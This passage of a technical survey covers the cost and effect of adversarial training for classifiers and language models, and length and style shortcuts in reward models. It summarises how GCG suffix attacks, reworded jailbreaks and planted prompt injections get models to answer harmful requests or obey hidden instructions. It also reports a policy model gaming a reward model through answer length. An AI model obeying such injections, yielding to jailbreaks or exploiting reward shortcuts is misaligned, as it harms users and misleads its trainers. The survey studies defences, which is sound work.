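The attack grew from 8 iterations in early rounds to 64 in late ones, because the models soon resisted a fixed attack. At 8 iterations, attacking 200 examples takes the equivalent of up to 70,000 passes, while training on 1,000 examples takes 1,000 passes. Nearly all the compute therefore goes to searching for attacks, so reusing old attacks from the pool saves a great deal of it.

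The outcome measure was the *attack success rate*, here the share of correctly classified examples that the model gets wrong after the attack. After five rounds, the rate fell from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, and further training brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given rate but more compute in total, because each round took more.

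Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the public data from these experiments to estimate how fast the required compute grows with model size. He fixed his method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes. For each run, he added up the compute used for attacks and training until the attack success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed at or below that level at the next test. Accuracy on unaltered text also had to stay within two points of its starting value. The main analysis covers the spam task, with two runs at each of eight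 model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

The cost fits a power law in the number of parameters:

$$\text{compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. Because all the Pythia models had the same amount of pretraining data, their pretraining cost is proportional to *N*. The cost of adversarial training as a share of pretraining therefore falls as *N*<sup>−0.40</sup>, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Converting those shares into operations shows why this isn't the same as getting cheaper:

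| | 7.6 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining operations | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 342 |
| Share for adversarial training | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training operations | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 34 |

The largest model is 342 times the size of the smallest, and its adversarial training takes about 34 times as much compute, with an interval of 12 to 95 times. Adversarial training falls as a share of pretraining compute only because pretraining compute grows even faster.

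As models get larger, worst-case training costs more, but its cost falls as a share of the cost of pretraining. A developer who has just paid for pretraining can reasonably compare the two, but someone who downloads the finished model for free faces only the rising cost of worst-case training. Developers also tend to train larger models on more data, which makes the share fall even faster without reducing what worst-case training costs.

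The number of training examples required, unlike the number of operations, falls as *N*<sup>−0.42</sup>. This quantifies the finding of Howe and colleagues that larger models learn more from each attacked example. Adversarial training may therefore be easier to afford for a large model when the attacked examples come from people, who are expensive, than when they come from a search that needs more compute as the model grows.

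The estimate of 0.60 is fairly stable within the data. Targets of 5% and 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and weaker test attacks gave 0.50. Leaving out one size at a time gave exponents between 0.55 and 0.66. On other tasks, the exponents were 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for checking whether two passwords match and 0.49 for comparing the lengths of two words. The word-length estimate was too uncertain to classify under Canale's rule.

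The biggest weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest 5. The attacks got stronger more slowly for the small models, so those models were probably trained with more compute than they needed, which would lower the exponent. Only the four smallest models had the same number of rounds. Fitting those four gives an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

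The compute required may also grow faster at larger sizes (p = 0.06). Extending the line to the hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters gives about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or two hours on one chip. That would be very little compute, but Canale's data stop at 2.6 billion parameters, and spam detection is an easy task with two possible answers.

Howe and colleagues also trained models against an attack that tries random tokens, which takes much less compute. When Canale applied the 10% target to those models, none reached it against GCG, at any size or on any of the four tasks. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%, so these experiments can't provide an exponent for the compute needed to reach the target.

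Even the stronger training covers only a narrow set of attacks. In Canale's analysis, both the training and the test attacks put junk tokens at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack's tokens to 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When they moved the tokens to the start, no model was reliably protected. Defending against attacks at several positions will probably require training on several, and the exponent for that training is unknown.

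Training a model to resist junk tokens also doesn't necessarily remove a spurious feature. A spam filter can learn to ignore random words at the end of an email and still treat every message about insurance as spam. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to meet a fixed safety target grows with model size. A similar measurement for a known spurious feature, using the same training recipe at every size, would be more useful for deciding whether to repair a large model.

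When an attacker exploits the shortcut, the computing needed for defence also depends on how much computing the attacker has. Howe and colleagues found that when the defender of a given model doubled the computing for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. The attacker's computing matters for spam filters, because spammers adapt, and much less for the hospital, where nobody is choosing X-rays to fool the model.

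### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained image models have become much more accurate on unaltered images. In 2017, the model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. The best vision transformer of Huang and colleagues scores 95.1%. Adversarial training probably still reduces accuracy, since an ordinary network of the same kind, trained on the same 50 million extra images, would likely score higher. The 76.9% on ImageNet matches an ordinary ResNet-50 but comes from a much stronger pretrained model, so that comparison may also hide a loss in accuracy.

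Howe and colleagues found that the language classifiers' accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, and any loss was small. A likely reason is that junk tokens at the end of an email leave the message intact, so a model can learn to ignore them without giving up useful evidence, whereas perturbing an image changes the evidence itself.

Worst-group training usually lowers average accuracy, because the shortcut does help on most examples. The results of Liu and colleagues, with all methods tuned for worst-group accuracy, give these averages:

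| Dataset | Average-loss training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 91.1% | 88.9% |

Average accuracy falls by a mean of 4.2 points with Just Train Twice and 2.8 with group DRO. Using group labels for the training data therefore reduces the loss of average accuracy and improves worst-group accuracy, although not on CivilComments.

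Whether the drop in average accuracy matters depends on how common the rare group is when the model is in use. In the tuned Waterbirds comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, average-loss training scored 97.0% on average and 63.7% on the worst group, while group DRO scored 93.5% and 91.4%. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both models, and the other groups keep their relative sizes, the two models make the same number of mistakes when waterbirds on land make up about 12% of the images, compared with 1.2% in the training data. Below 12%, group DRO makes more mistakes in total, so it is the better choice only if mistakes on the rare group are more serious than other mistakes, as they may be for patients at a hospital where pneumonia is rare.

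## Cheaper adversarial training for language models

Adversarial training is much slower on text than on images because words, unlike pixels, can't change in small steps. Most of the faster methods treat words as if they could change gradually.

### Why searching through text is slow

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 or more, and turns each token into an embedding. A backward pass computes how the loss would respond to a tiny shift in that embedding, but the shifted embedding almost never corresponds to a real token. The other tokens' embeddings are farther away, where the gradient may predict the loss poorly, so GCG, the token-swapping attack that Howe and colleagues used, has to run the model on each candidate. Ten free tokens allow about 10<sup>47</sup> combinations, so any search can test only a tiny fraction of them.

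Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, say the fastest gradient-guided attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. Their training set has 19,157 examples, so attacking each once would take about 320 GPU-hours. They instead had one language model propose rewordings and another score the results, making 240 attempts per example. Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, and they also paid fees for the two outside models.

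### Perturbing the input embeddings

*Continuous adversarial training* (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the requirement that the altered input be real text. It adds a small change to each token's embedding and finds the worst change with projected gradient descent, as for images. Its main use is against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts built to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a loss equivalent to

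$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y^{-} \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y^{+} \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here *E*(*x*) is the embedded harmful request, *y*<sup>−</sup> is a harmful response and *y*<sup>+</sup> is a refusal. δ\* is the change that makes the harmful response most likely, with a limit of ε on each token. The last term trains the model on ordinary instructions so that it stays useful, and α sets the balance.

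Each search step takes one forward pass and one backward pass to the embeddings. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ten steps and then updated the model on both the altered and the unaltered text. They estimate that this takes about as much computation as eight ordinary training passes.

Fu and Wang applied CAT to six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which took less than 17 minutes per model. They then attacked the models with GCG on 100 harmful requests. They also measured how often a judge preferred each model's ordinary answers to those of an older reference model:

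| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Attacks succeeded less often on every model, but the quality of ordinary answers also fell, and for Mistral it collapsed. Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAT lowered an earlier Mistral version's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, only from 54.4% to 53.6%.

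It isn't obvious why training on inputs that no one could type should protect against inputs that people can. Fu and Wang offer a proof for a simplified case, a linear transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt. An attacker may shift the last *M* of the *N* examples by up to ρ each. The trained model's error under attack is then at most

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

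where σ<sub>i</sub> are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. If these values stay fixed, a larger training budget ε lowers the bound.

The proof makes the transfer from embeddings to inputs plausible, but it falls well short of showing that it happens in real language models. Lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, and part of this bound doesn't shrink with ε. The attacker in the proof also makes small continuous changes to the inputs, whereas a real attacker swaps whole tokens.

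Fu and Wang also used the bound to design a penalty that keeps the singular values close together. With the penalty, Vicuna's win rate after training was 65.1% instead of 36.7%, and GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But Llama-3.1's win rate dropped further, to 29.7%. The runs with the penalty also used a lower α (0.1 instead of 0.5), which puts less weight on the adversarial part of the loss. Varying the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect, so the lower α may explain much of the improvement.

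### Perturbing an intermediate layer

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) makes the same kind of change deeper inside the model. If *H*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) contains the model's internal vectors at layer *l*, the loss for a classifier is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x;\, H_l(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The attack only requires backpropagating to layer *l*, which saves some computation. With eight search steps, LAT takes about as much computation as seven ordinary passes.

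He and colleagues compared LAT and CAT with R2D2, the training on a pool of real text attacks that Howe and colleagues used. They trained classifiers of film reviews and attacked them by adding ten tokens to the end of each review. The table converts their estimates of computation into ordinary passes per training example and gives the share of GCG attacks that succeeded:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: passes | GCG success | Qwen-2.5-3B: passes | GCG success | Pythia-1.4B: passes | GCG success |
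|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 97% | – | 99% | – | 97% |
| R2D2 (real text) | 163 | 58% | 35 | 35% | 40 | 19% |
| CAT | 8 | 8% | 8 | 35% | 8 | 19% |
| LAT | 7 | 2% | 7 | 10% | 7 | 14% |

On this task, LAT protects better than R2D2 and uses between a fifth and a twentieth of the computation. However, R2D2 ran for only four to seven rounds and might have improved with more. He and colleagues also tried several layers and budgets for LAT and report the best, which may account for some of its lead. Each figure comes from 100 reviews, so differences of a few points mean little. The test attack was also fairly weak, with ten rounds of token swaps.

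### Adding real text and harder examples

Small changes to embeddings don't cover every way an attacker can word a request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models still answer harmful requests rewritten in the past tense or translated into another language. They attribute this to the training prompts. CAT finds the worst change near each prompt in a fixed set, but a translated request isn't near any of them.

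MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds real text attacks, including paraphrased requests, to the embedding changes. Its loss has the same form as CAT's, but the search covers both kinds of change. Zhang and colleagues describe its running time as comparable to CAT's. That would make sense if the paraphrases are written before training, because each update would then need as many search steps as CAT's.

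Zhang and colleagues tested MixAT beside CAT and CAPO, a variant of CAT that trains the model to prefer the refusal over the harmful response by a fixed margin. Averaged over plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and two automatic attacks, success rates were as follows:

| Model | No defence | CAT | CAPO | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 22.6% | 1.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 44.1% | – |
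| Llama-2-7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 0% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 6.3% | – | 3.1% |

On both models where Zhang and colleagues tested it, MixAT did better than the CAT version they had trained themselves. On Zephyr, GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests after CAT and on none after MixAT. The test used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the success rate of a single automatic attack by 2.5 points. Training runs also vary a lot. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests against their CAT version, but on only 2.5% against the version CAT's developers released. Over all four kinds of attack, the average success rate was 1.3% against the released version and 3.1% against MixAT.

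Hu and colleagues widen the set of prompts before applying CAT. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given response, to write 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful behaviour. They run the target model on all of them and keep the 16 that work best for each type, giving 1,600 training prompts. They report much better protection than earlier methods gave. Generating and scoring about 100,000 candidates brings back some of the computation that CAT was meant to avoid, but this happens once, before training, rather than at every update.

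Another cheap improvement is to put more weight on the examples with the highest loss, as worst-group training does for groups. The method of Zhang and colleagues, called WARDEN, replaces the average adversarial loss with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda r + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

where *L*<sub>i</sub> is the loss on example *i*, *r* limits how far the weights may move from equal, and κ keeps the calculation stable. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(*L*<sub>i</sub>/(λ + κ)). With λ + κ = 1, two examples with losses of 0.5 and 2 get 18% and 82% of the weight. With λ + κ = 10, they get 46% and 54%.

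WARDEN needs no extra search steps. Compared with CAPO, it cut the average attack success rate on Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6%, with no loss on the ordinary tests. On Zephyr it cut the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model's score on 40 harmless questions fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, probably because it refused many of them.

### Training fewer weights

Practitioners often fine-tune large models with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA). The original weights stay frozen, and each chosen weight matrix gets a pair of thin trainable matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

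Adapters reduce the computation in adversarial training much less than one might expect from these numbers. Freezing the weights only avoids computing their gradients, which the search for attacks doesn't use. Those gradients make up about 9% of the computation in the eight-step version of LAT above. The rest remains because every search step still has to run through the frozen model.

In practice, adapters can even make training slower. He and colleagues timed CAT with adapters against LAT with all the weights, using eight search steps for both. They also timed LAT-ReFT, their own low-rank version of LAT:

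| Model | Measure | CAT with adapters | LAT, all weights | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Seconds per step | 0.791 | 0.652 | 0.444 |
| | Peak memory (GB) | 25.3 | 25.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Seconds per step | 0.861 | 0.647 | 0.565 |
| | Peak memory (GB) | 51.2 | 56.4 | 14.8 |

CAT trained less than 1% of the parameters but took 21% longer per step on Pythia and 33% longer on Qwen, and it saved hardly any memory. By the formulas that He and colleagues use, the adapter version should need slightly fewer operations, so the delay more likely comes from the overhead of many small extra matrix multiplications, which operation counts largely ignore.

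LAT-ReFT is faster because it also makes the attack search cheaper. It trains one small correction at a single layer, which replaces an internal vector *h* with

$$h + R^\top (W h + b - R h)$$

where *R* projects *h* onto 64 dimensions, and *W* and *b* determine what to put there. This is at most 0.02% of the model's parameters. The gradient for the update stops at that layer and doesn't have to cross the whole model. For the attack search, the method uses a copy of the model without the least important quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks.

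Reducing the computation also reduces protection. GCG attacks on the film-review classifiers succeeded 15% of the time on Llama, 26% on Qwen and 33% on Pythia, compared with 2%, 10% and 14% for full LAT. The method is also sensitive to design choices. On Pythia, removing half of the neurons instead of a quarter raised GCG success to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%. Correcting only the last token instead of the last 20 raised GCG success from 26% to 61% when the search used the complete model.

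Low-rank training may lose less relative to training all the weights when the method has no search for attacks that it could weaken. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that refusal in several models depends heavily on one direction in their internal vectors, and that jailbreaks tend to suppress it. Their method finds this direction, removes it and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then finds the new direction that refusal depends on and repeats the process with both removed. The removal is a fixed projection, so an update needs no attack steps. Average attack success over six kinds of jailbreak fell to 1.6%, and adapters with about 5% of the parameters did as well as training all the weights.

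### Comparing the cheap versions with real text

Classifiers seem to lose nothing on film reviews when training avoids real text attacks, but this isn't true of every task. He and colleagues also trained Pythia to check whether two passwords match, a task from Howe and colleagues. After LAT, GCG still succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 92% without any defence. LAT-ReFT reduced the success rate to 52% and R2D2 to 4%.

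He and colleagues suggest input length as the explanation. The password prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens change them far more than they change a film review. Some of R2D2's lead may also come from the set-up, since its training attacks and the test used examples from the same part of the data. But that was also true of the film reviews, where R2D2 did worse than LAT.

Chen and colleagues experimented with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while doing something else. They started with Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains a model on fixed examples of planted instructions. They tried to improve it by adding ten adjustable embeddings to each planted instruction and optimising them against the current model. They tested three positions for these embeddings, with five or ten search steps for each.

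None of the six configurations did better than the fixed text. Attack success was between 2.2% and 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The two configurations that reached 2.2% also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 46.7% to 25.9% in one case and 38.9% in the other.

This is weaker evidence against embedding attacks than it looks, because the test used only fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues tested other versions of the same Llama model with adaptive attacks as well. In the first two of these, called Genetic and TAP, a language model rewrites the planted instruction up to 800 times per example. In the third, PISmith, the attacker first trains a model to write injections and then makes ten attempts:

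| Training | Fixed attacks | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text (Meta-SecAlign) | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Text attacks on the current model | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| The same attacks, with the SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Embedding attacks, best configuration | 2.2% | – | – | – |

Training on adaptive text did slightly worse than training on fixed text against fixed attacks, but it cut the success of adaptive attacks by about two thirds or more. The same could be true of training on embedding attacks, and only an adaptive test would show it. The experiment also covers only one model, and it inserted extra embeddings, whereas CAT changes the embeddings of the whole prompt. The drop in MMLU-Pro scores is a stronger objection.

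Some of the protection in the table comes from the loss and not from the attacks. Meta-SecAlign uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a good response over a bad one while staying close to a reference copy of itself. The reference copy reads the same input, including the planted instruction, and tends to obey it. The model therefore has to stay close to the behaviour that it is supposed to lose. Chen and colleagues give the reference the clean input instead:

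$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x') - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

Here *d*(*y*) measures how much more likely a response *y* is under the trained model, which reads the input *x*′ with the planted instruction, than under the reference copy *p*<sub>0</sub>, which reads the clean input *x*. In the loss, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the response to the user's request, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the response to the planted instruction, σ is the logistic function and β sets how closely the model follows the reference. The change needs no extra passes. For each example, the gradient points the same way as with DPO but is larger when the planted instruction strongly affected the original model. SecPO therefore also puts more weight on the hard cases. CAPO's loss, as Zhang and colleagues write it, also compares the model with a reference that sees the unaltered prompt,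 so the idea is compatible with embedding attacks.

Other people can also reuse real text attacks. Chen and colleagues saved the attacks they had found against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained Qwen3.6-27B on them without searching for new ones. This took 7 hours on 8 GPUs (56 GPU-hours). With the SecPO loss, the Genetic attack succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% against Meta-SecAlign, and average scores on ordinary tests didn't drop. With DPO and the same saved attacks, the Genetic attack still succeeded 60.9% of the time. A practitioner who can find a suitable set of saved attacks may therefore not need to run a new search.

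Estimates of how much protection adversarial training gives vary between studies, even for the same method, model and kind of attack. For CAT on Llama-2-7B, Coalson and Hong found that GCG success fell from 58.0% to 19.5%, Fu and Wang found that it fell from 41.0% to 23.6%, and Zhang and colleagues found no change from 32.5%. The studies used different requests and settings, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

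Embedding and latent attacks are a reasonable first choice for training classifiers of long texts, where they have matched or beaten real text attacks using a fraction of the compute. For short inputs, or against attackers who can reword their text many times, the evidence favours including real text attacks in training.

### From attack success to shortcuts

All these studies measure how often an attack succeeds. None measures how much a model relies on a known spurious feature, so their evidence on shortcuts is indirect.

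The past-tense requests that Hu and colleagues describe come closest to a spurious feature. Whether a request is harmful rarely depends on its tense, so a model that refuses a request in the present tense but answers it in the past tense is relying partly on wording that accompanied harmful requests in training. CAT on a fixed set of prompts evidently doesn't remove this shortcut. Adding past-tense prompts should weaken it, for the same reason that varying the backgrounds worked on Waterbirds.

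Adversarial training can also leave or create other shortcuts. After LAT-ReFT, random tokens at the end of a film review still changed Qwen's answer in 38% of cases, while GCG changed it in 26%. He and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards calling negative reviews positive. The loss of useful answers after CAT may have a similar cause, because refusing anything that resembles a harmful request is an easy way to lower the adversarial loss.

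The theory of Moayeri and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect for a known spurious feature. In CAT as Fu and Wang define it, every token has its own perturbation budget, so the adversary can fully alter a spurious word and the core words at the same time, much as an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> adversary can alter every pixel. That removes one reason for the model to shift its reliance to the spurious word. But the budget must still be large enough to obscure that word without obscuring the rest of the sentence.

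The position of the changes also matters. The LAT experiments on film reviews altered only the vectors of the last 20 tokens. A spam filter trained this way could still receive the word "insurance" unaltered at the top of an email, so it might well keep using that word as a shortcut.

MultiNLI would be a good dataset for testing this, because its groups are known and the spurious feature is a few negation words. A researcher could train one model with CAT and another on the average loss, then compare their accuracy on entailment pairs that contain a negation word. This would take about eight passes per example, which is less computation than most of the attack tests above.

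## Removing length and style shortcuts from reward models

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the language model learns to write long answers. Length is the best-known spurious feature in reward models and is easy to count, so researchers measure reliance on it directly, unlike in the jailbreak studies.

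### How length gets into the scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Its training data consist of prompts *x*, each with two answers, one of which (*y*<sub>w</sub>) an annotator preferred to the other (*y*<sub>l</sub>). The standard loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The data don't record why the annotator preferred an answer, so anything that preferred answers tend to share can reduce the loss.

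Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the length shortcut on three datasets. WebGPT contains questions with human preferences, Stack contains technical questions with upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-made preferences. They also balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
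| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Even such a slight imbalance could produce the strong correlation in WebGPT. If length were the only cue, a bonus of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points, for the longer answer would minimise the loss. That small bonus can decide most of the ranking if the model has learnt little else, as its accuracy of 61.5% suggests. Singhal and colleagues found that the model's predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most training pairs, and that its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

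Formatting and tone have similar effects. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of human annotators. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

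When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data contained a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. People in the experiment often preferred lists too, so they disagreed with the models in only about 15% of cases, compared with more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. A list can make an answer easier to use, so it is partly a core feature, as is length when the extra words contain information.

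### How a language model exploits the shortcut

Singhal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on the WebGPT reward model's scores. The language model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and its average score rose by 0.82. To find out how much of the gain came from length, they sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band. The gain within bands was 0.02, or 2% of the total. That figure is rough because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. In a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the gain within bands was 15% of the total.

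They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training on the real reward model. Length alone doesn't explain this result, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons.

Penalising length during reinforcement learning was unreliable. On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty failed to converge. The other changes to reinforcement learning that worked still left answers longer than they were before training. This suggests that the problem should be fixed in the reward model.

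Balancing the reward model's training data worked well on Stack. The language model's answers became shorter than the original model's (148 tokens against 203), and judges preferred them to the answers from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, balancing left the reward model's accuracy close to chance, and on RLCD it hardly reduced the correlation with length. Some loss of accuracy is expected because longer answers also win more often in the test pairs. But balancing can only discard pairs, so it can't supply examples of core features that the dataset lacks.

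### Searching for bad answers with high scores

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, generate the missing examples by training a language model to fool the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Train an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly.
2. Keep the answers that the target scores above the ordinary language model's average and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
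3. Pair each one with a good ordinary answer, and label the ordinary answer as better.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Repeat the process against the new reward model.

The final reward model uses the standard loss, and the worst-case part is in the attacker's objective:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

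Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the target's score, *r*<sub>2</sub> is the second model's score, *T*(*x*) is the ordinary language model's average score on the prompt, and *C* is a constant that makes the second case always worse. If λ is 10 and *T* is 0, an answer that both models score at 1 gives the attacker a reward of −9, while an answer that the target scores at 1 and the second model scores at −2 gives a reward of 21. The second reward model thus replaces a human judge of quality.

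The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third, with 340 billion parameters, to answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on each model.

Adversarial training raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, only from 83.3% to 84.0%. It had a much larger effect on the language model trained afterwards, which kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. In a simulation where a stronger reward model defined true quality, the best result improved only slightly, so the main benefit is more stable training.

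The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training of the reward model and the language model. Of the extra 448 hours, 384 went to training the attacker twice and 64 to retraining the reward model. Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attacks resemble one another.

Adv-RM's main weakness matters a great deal for length. If both reward models favour long answers, they both give a long, empty answer a high score, so the attacker isn't rewarded for writing one. In the simulation, the language model showed little tendency to exploit length, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

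### Writing controlled pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a Google DeepMind method that creates hard cases by rewriting answers. A language model first lists the core features, or "causal attributes", that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then makes an answer better or worse in one of these attributes, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

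To make the reward model indifferent to spurious features, Crome takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question. Two answers about exercise, one short and one long, are equally useless as replies to a question about tax. The training data label them as a tie, so the reward model can't reduce its loss by favouring the longer one. Srivastava and colleagues therefore don't have to name or edit any spurious feature. The loss is

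$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and λ is 1 in the experiments. The first sum covers the original pairs as well as the rewritten ones. A tie costs 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points. Crome doesn't search for the worst case during training, but it keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

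For reward models that output a single score, accuracy on RewardBench was as follows. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers written for other prompts to the comparisons:

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Most of the 9-billion-parameter model's improvement came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell by one point. The gains are larger than Adv-RM's, but the base models and training data differ, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better.

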